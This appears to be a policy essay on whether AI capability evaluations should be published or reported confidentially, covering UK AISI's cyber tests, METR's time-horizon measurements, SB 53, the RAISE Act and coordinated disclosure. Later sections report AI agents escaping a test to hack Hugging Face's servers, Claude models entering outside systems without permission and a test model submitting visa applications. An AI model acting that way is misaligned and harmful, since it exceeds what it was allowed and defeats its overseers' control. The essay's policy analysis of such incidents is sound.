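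Christiano's estimate probably doesn't carry over to 2026. He notes that the average payback across all kinds of progress must be zero, because if everything moves forward by a day, powerful AI arrives a day sooner. Only neglected areas have a positive payback, and agents are no longer neglected. Published scores affect progress mainly by attracting money, much of which pays for chips. He thinks more and better computing power has a negative payback, so an early gain there would speed up later progress too.

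*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, published a few months before Christiano's post, criticized the overhang argument he had made elsewhere. According to the essay, progress compounds, so even a small early advance can bring a catastrophe much closer.

A critic replied that compounding doesn't have this effect when growth is exponential. A boost then brings every later milestone forward by the time the field would have needed to make the same gain without it. If capability doubles every year, a 10% boost saves about 50 days, whether it comes now or in three years.

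Another participant suggested that the essay might be right if growth were faster than exponential, as it could be if AI did more and more of the research. Suppose the percentage growth rate is proportional to capability, so that progress ends in a sudden surge. A 10% boost to capability four years before the surge would bring it forward by 4.4 months, while the same boost one year before would bring it forward by only 1.1 months. Early acceleration would then be worse than late acceleration, and Christiano's argument requires the opposite.

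Christiano also welcomed better agents because they worked in steps that people could read, which he thought made them safer than larger models with the same abilities. A critic in the comments expected developers to train agents on whole tasks instead, which would make the systems harder to check. Christiano disagreed and offered to bet. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) describes large increases in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, so the critic's forecast about training methods looks better so far.

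The same critic still favoured sharing test results. Christiano told another reader that people could support sharing either because they valued information about capabilities or because they welcomed better agents. People can therefore support publishing without relying on the overhang argument, but they then have to count the full harm of any acceleration.

### Supporters who expected some acceleration

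In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, offered grants for better measurements of what AI agents can do. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the programme, expected it to bring superhuman AI somewhat closer. She thought it was still worth doing because good measurements could convince people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and could support rules that require stronger precautions as capabilities rise.

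Before going ahead with the programme, Cotra asked 47 experienced people working on catastrophic AI risk whether it would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who answered, 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative and four had no idea, although 11 said their first instinct was that the question was complicated.

The survey shows that few respondents wanted to stop the programme, but it's weak evidence that they were right. One critic objected that Cotra had chosen the respondents herself, that the survey wasn't anonymous, and that she had a lot of influence over funding in their field. Cotra also wasn't independent of Christiano. She disclosed that they were married and that his organisation's testing team couldn't apply.

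Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the four without a view, doubted that anyone had a workable plan for what to do if a test revealed a serious danger. He also thought tests could miss the real problems and make people feel safe.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that announcing milestones on the way to human-level AI would make rivals race harder. He now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies have built, whether or not the American public is told. He points out that the wartime atomic bomb project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

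Kokotajlo wants companies to publish internal measurements, let employees talk about internal models and give thousands of outside researchers access. A sceptic replied that this would show rivals which research directions work and help them raise money. The sceptic also pointed out that American companies probably can't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project.

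OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort partly supports each of them. A rumour was enough to prompt it, as Kokotajlo would expect, but the effort also showed that OpenAI had spare capacity it could redirect in response to news.

In an online debate in February 2026, some critics argued that AI benchmarks do more harm than good because they give companies clear targets, encourage them to compete for first place, help them measure their own progress and attract investment. Supporters answered that benchmarks improve forecasts, show which defences to build and could help verify a future treaty.

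The critics also doubted that people with power would respond to a worrying result. One critic noted that companies had released models that might have crossed their own danger thresholds, and that nobody had been able to stop them. This claim can be checked against what British officials did later that year.

### Britain's response to Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced the model, two ministers cited the tests in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). The ministers wrote that AISI had found Mythos substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had assessed before, and that AISI estimated the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months instead of every eight. Doubling every four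 months produces an eightfold increase over a year, compared with a nearly threefold increase at the slower rate.

Kendall and Jarvis asked every business to discuss cyber risk at its next board meeting, get a basic security certificate called Cyber Essentials, and sign up for free government warnings of possible attacks.

The communications regulator, Ofcom, followed on 21 April. In a letter titled *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) cited AISI's tests and told operators of essential services to assess and reduce the risks from leading AI models. She relied on security duties the operators already had, and said Ofcom would contact them to review their progress.

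In both cases, people with authority used an assessment within days of its publication to ask for specific action. The letters don't show how many companies complied, or that officials needed the test results to act, since Anthropic's own announcement might have prompted similar letters.

The ministers could have received AISI's findings in confidence, since AISI is part of Kendall's department. They could also have given the same advice without mentioning Mythos, because the government already recommended those steps for defending against ordinary attacks. The published assessment gave businesses a reason to treat this familiar advice as urgent, which a confidential report they never saw could not have done.

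Publication also let readers check how officials described the test results. Kendall and Jarvis called Mythos "substantially more capable" than earlier models, while Black called it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws. An operator who noticed the difference could check AISI's results through the link in Black's letter. The ministers also didn't explain what was doubling every four months, so a company that wanted to plan with the figure needed AISI's published work.

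Rivals probably learned little from AISI's tests, because Anthropic had published its own benchmark results with the announcement. The tests mostly added independent confirmation, which was more useful to a company director than to an engineer at OpenAI.

### The Zero Energy test

In December AISI published a more alarming result, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. Unlike earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for the models to find, and its security was much stronger. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to last much longer.

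| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps British organisations defend their networks, responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency told organisations to take systems off the internet where possible and fix flaws in the rest within hours instead of days. It also said that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. The agency expects freely downloadable models to reach similar abilities during 2027, because they trail the leading models by an estimated four to six months.

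AISI also published the test's limits. It had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer can do. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. KBY Technologies quotes the NCSC's warning that the results aren't proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. A reader who heard only that AI had beaten Britain's hardest test could easily have taken this as proof that it can.

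The NCSC didn't need publication to learn the results. It had reviewed the network's design, and its same-day response suggests it saw the findings early. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and published on 1 December, which left more than two weeks for private briefings. If the models had found a flaw in a particular product, a confidential report to its maker would have been better, because a public one would also have alerted attackers to the flaw.

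The NCSC wanted every organisation with systems on the internet to act, and it couldn't brief them all in secret. The details were also useful to those organisations. The typical cost of $168 means price won't deter many attackers, and the lack of defenders in the test gives companies a reason to invest in detecting intruders. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, spread the news well beyond the British organisations that the NCSC advises.

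Rivals learned more from this assessment than they would from an ordinary benchmark score. They can use OpenAI's released models, but they can't switch off the safeguards to see what the models can do without them. But OpenAI had already announced that both models met its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, so the results were probably not much of a surprise. For the same reason, withholding the models' names would have hidden little.

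AISI expects to test other companies' leading models. If it publishes each model's time and cost on the same network, readers will be able to rank the developers by how well their models hack. AISI could give defenders nearly all the same information by publishing only the lowest cost that any model achieved.

### What METR's measurements changed

METR's time horizon is the length of task a model completes about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that the best model in January 2026 had a horizon of about five hours of human work, and that she expected about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which led her to think her forecast was much too low.

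The measurements have also reassured people. Greenblatt had thought that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning and their largest training runs went well, but horizons stayed below that. He found that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically, and concluded that progress had been somewhat, but not dramatically, faster than before.

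Greenblatt's case is better evidence for publication than Cotra's, because by March 2026 Cotra worked at METR and could have seen its results even if they were unpublished. A confidential report to governments would not have helped an outside researcher like Greenblatt or the readers who used his estimates. But both cases are changes in forecasts, and neither led directly to an official decision.

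The measurements are also becoming less precise, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers about 16 months of progress at the 2025 rate, which is too wide for a rule that depends on whether a model has passed a particular horizon. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

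### Relying on developers' own claims

Without published independent results, most outsiders would have only the developers' claims. New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, was close to this position with Mythos. In *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, the agency writes that "Anthropic says" the model can find unknown software flaws and turn them into working attacks. British ministers could cite their own institute instead. Independent confirmation was especially useful because Anthropic had a commercial interest in the model's reputation.

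Outside testers still depend on developers. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before release using access to the model, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely to be capable of fully automating AI research. Anthropic didn't pay for the assessment, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

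METR published these arrangements with its findings, so readers can decide how far to trust the results, but they can't tell what the summary would have contained without Anthropic's edits. METR also refers readers to a separate assessment of automation at Anthropic that drew on much more internal information.

A confidential report to a government could contain even more, because the company wouldn't have to worry about rivals reading it. It would also help the people best placed to act on a dangerous internal model. But other governments, independent researchers and the public would still have to trust someone else's account of the result.

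### Do results change policy?

Britain's response shows that the critics in the February debate were wrong to expect officials to ignore published tests. They were closer to the truth about whether the tests would restrain developers. The letters and the NCSC's advice asked companies to protect themselves from AI models, but did not ask any developer to slow down or delay a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards on, within days of AISI's tests.

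This is a benefit even if it doesn't slow the race, because a company that repairs its software faster is safer whichever developer leads. But Christiano's post is mainly about a different benefit, reducing the risk that AI systems escape human control, and better network security addresses only part of that risk. The British documents contain no test of his guess that understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

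Officials would be more likely to restrain a developer if they had decided in advance how to respond to a given result, as Cotra hoped when she funded better measurements. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is such a rule, but OpenAI wrote it and judges when a model has met it. Constantin reports that AISI's results supported the company's rating. A confidential report would have let the British government compare OpenAI's precautions with its promises. Because AISI published the results, customers, legislators and other governments can do the same.

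## Reporting rules and practice: who is told what, and when

AISI could have reported its Zero Energy results differently. It could have announced only that an AI model had broken into the network, left out the model's name, waited until the spring, or told only network defenders. Each choice would have weakened at least one way an assessment can affect the race, but would also have left outsiders worse off in some way.

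### Scores, names, timing and recipients

Rivals learn less from a statement that a model has crossed a threshold than from its score. Suppose a competitor thinks a new model could score between 160 and 180 on Epoch's index. If the developer announces only that the model has passed 170, the competitor still faces a ten-point range, or more than eight months of progress at the recent rate. A published score as uncertain as o3's would narrow the range to about three points, or less than three months. Rivals that see only the threshold result find it harder to tell whether they are nearly tied, which is when developers take the least care in the one-shot race models.

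When a developer reports only whether a model has crossed a threshold, outsiders can't see the detail or the trend. Companies couldn't learn from OpenAI's "Critical" rating that a break-in might cost an attacker about $168. Outsiders also can't distinguish a model just below a threshold from a harmless one. News that a model has crossed a dramatic threshold can attract more publicity than a number, so this kind of report does little to keep customers and investors from reacting.

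Leaving model names out of published results mainly weakens the commercial pressure. In May 2024 AISI published test results for five models identified only by colours, such as Red and Purple, so no company could advertise how its model ranked. But buyers couldn't use the results to choose a product, and an official who read that an unnamed model had useful knowledge of chemical weapons wouldn't have known which company to question.

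Delaying publication matters most for internal models, because rivals can test a released model within days. Recent leaders have rarely stayed in first place for much more than three months, so a result published three months late is weak evidence of who is ahead now. But defenders also lose those three months, which are at least half the time the British NCSC estimates they have before freely downloadable models catch up.

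Confidential reporting weakens every route by which capability assessments could intensify the race, provided the results stay confidential. In Ding's model, a confidential channel also makes rivals less likely to try to catch up after a public warning. However, people outside the channel learn neither the results nor whether the recipients acted on them.

Developers can combine these choices, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview when it gave partners early access, published scores and withheld the details of many unfixed flaws.

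### What the rules require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets different duties for companies' released and internal models. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

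When a large developer releases a model, it has to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card is enough, and the law doesn't require scores. If the company assesses catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, it instead sends a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and only staff who need the information may read them.

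California therefore keeps results confidential before a model's release, when rivals would learn the most from them, and requires publication once the model is released and rivals could run the tests themselves. Giving an outside group access to a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as releasing it, so a company can have the model independently tested without having to publish a report.

| Rules | What officials receive | What becomes public | What may be left out | Status in early December 2026 |
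| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports, normally within 15 days; summaries of risk from internal use | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments at release | Trade secrets; details that affect security or public safety | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours; summaries of risk from internal use | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
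| EU code of practice | A full report on each model by its release; incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Sensitive business information; details that would weaken safeguards | Voluntary, but linked to a law in force |
| White House accord | No regular reports specified | A plan and timeline for safety controls | Not addressed | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |

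New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York and California require identical safety frameworks and release reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The biggest difference is how quickly companies must report an incident. New York gives them 72 hours and, like California, exempts these reports from its public-records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026). The state opened registration on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a team to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

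The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives officials much more information than it gives the public. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the risk assessment and safeguards for each of its most advanced models. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing it helps people assess or reduce the risks. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against model developers since 2 August 2026.

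The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is much looser. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) lists its four layers: internal safety controls, a company team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. Mascellino mentions no duty to publish the audits or send them to the government. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

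None of these rules stops a company from advertising its scores in mathematics or programming. They can influence what rivals learn about dangerous capabilities and internal models, but they have little effect on the rankings that attract customers and investors.

The rules on incidents also have gaps. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception counts only if it is aimed at getting around its own developer's controls and the risk of catastrophe clearly rises. OpenAI had opposed the law, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

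Companies have sometimes disclosed more than the law requires. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has described four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed a similar incident. Rivals can learn something about the models' abilities from such reports, but the reports mainly show that a developer lost control of a test, so they are hard to use as advertising.

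### Testing before release

Governments examine some models before the public can use them. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets federal agencies test advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that companies may choose whether to take part. PPC Land (2026) compares the arrangement with the Biden administration's mandatory one, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

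A month is about a third of the longest recent lead at the frontier, so a leak about a test would give rivals useful notice. This is a reason to keep results confidential until release, but a weaker reason to keep the procedure confidential. Yet in September the government still hadn't published its framework for these tests. In their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups urged Trump to release it. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what a company has agreed to or what happens if a model does badly.

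Results that one government receives in confidence may not reach another. The European Commission did not confirm an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos until 1 June, according to PPC Land. That was nearly eight weeks after Anthropic announced the model. Until then, European officials without access had to rely on what Anthropic and AISI had made public.

### Who controls what testers publish

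Testers who use released models can publish whatever they find, and rankings are often their main product. Testers who need early access or inside information have to negotiate what they can publish. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its Mythos 5.2 assessment. Readers can't see what, if anything, either company removed.

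SB 53 handles redaction better for the documents it requires companies to publish. A company may redact them to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A developer could argue that the exact abilities of its best model are a trade secret, so how much it has to disclose depends largely on how strictly the state's attorney general reads that exception. The rule doesn't cover a report that an outside evaluator publishes itself.

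Evaluators' policies have also changed. AISI and METR used to withhold the names of the models they tested, but by 2026 both named models and published measurements for each. CAISI, however, has stopped publishing results on how Chinese models manipulate content, according to Congressman Khanna. These policies affect what competitors and the public learn at least as much as the laws do, and evaluators can change them without anyone's approval.

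### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what a company's staff may tell an evaluator. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the company said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

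The three fired researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote in the letter that they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

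The public evidence isn't enough to decide between these accounts, because nobody has published the messages or the policies in question. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can share information for a good reason and still break a rule. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, because details of its internal models could help rivals or attackers.

SB 53 offers limited help here. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power over them or the problem. It doesn't mention outside evaluators, even those the company has invited in. An employee who isn't sure what they may tell METR therefore has a strong reason to say less. METR's findings about internal models depend on such conversations,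 so this caution would make its assessments less reliable for all readers, including governments.

### Coordinated disclosure

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) proposed a confidential US system for reporting and responding to AI capabilities that are "dual-use", meaning useful for both peaceful and harmful purposes. Developers, government testers or independent researchers who found evidence of a dangerous capability would send it to a central coordinator. The coordinator would judge how serious the finding was and pass important ones to defenders, such as the agencies responsible for cybersecurity or biological threats, who would investigate further and respond. The aim was to give the government and others as much time as possible before the capability became widely available.

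The idea resembles a long-standing practice in software security. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. The comparison is imperfect because a repair removes the flaw, while defenders can't remove an ability from every future AI model. They can only prepare for it, for example by isolating vulnerable computers or checking orders for dangerous genetic material. The researcher's plan to publish also gives the maker a deadline, which puts pressure on it to act. None of the confidential channels in the American state laws has such a deadline.

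Parts of the proposal now exist, though not necessarily because of it. California and New York have each designated an office to receive reports, and the federal government has voluntary tests before release. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in October Trump's AI task force gave Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, the job of building a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and other problems.

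No organization has a clear duty to pass what it learns to the people who have to respond. In April Anthropic took on this role itself with Mythos Preview. It acted quickly, but a company in that role decides which defenders get help first. A public coordinator would have less commercial interest in that choice, but it would also know less about the model.

### Leaks, inaction and reports nobody can check

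Confidential reports become harder to keep secret as more defenders receive them. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. If 50 organisations each had an independent 1% chance of leaking a finding, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%.

In Ding's example, a confidential report lowers the risk of an accident by 2 percentage points, while pursuit by a rival raises it by 4. If every leak led to pursuit, compulsory confidential reports would reduce the risk overall only if fewer than half of them leaked. A 40% chance of a leak would wipe out four-fifths of the benefit.

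The AI industry doesn't keep secrets especially well. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a leaked Anthropic prospectus and a New York Times report on internal warnings at OpenAI. Leaks may also be less accurate than published results, as was the rumour that prompted OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

Even a report that stays secret and reaches the right person may have no effect. According to the New York Times report that Basu describes, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Officials can ignore reports too. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports of critical incidents, but it doesn't require anyone to review the summaries about internal models or give the office power to delay a dangerous model. The attorney general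 can seek up to $1 million per violation, less than OpenAI reportedly spent on the Navier–Stokes proof, if a company fails to report, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own safety framework.

Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that an Anthropic test model's submission of visa applications prompted the federal task force's first action. Its leaders then warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But according to Stan, the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

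The public has little way to find out which reports officials have ignored. From January 2027, California will publish an annual summary of critical incidents without naming companies, but the law doesn't require a summary of the risk assessments for internal models. The law also expressly lets officials share incident reports with the state legislature and the federal government, but has no similar provision for the risk assessments. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. A serious warning would then be less likely to be missed because one office overlooked it, but more recipients could leak it, and the public still wouldn't see the reports.

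State offices could reduce this problem without telling rivals much about anyone's capabilities. They could publish how many assessments of internal models they have received, how many they have read, and how often they have asked a company for more information or passed a warning to defenders.
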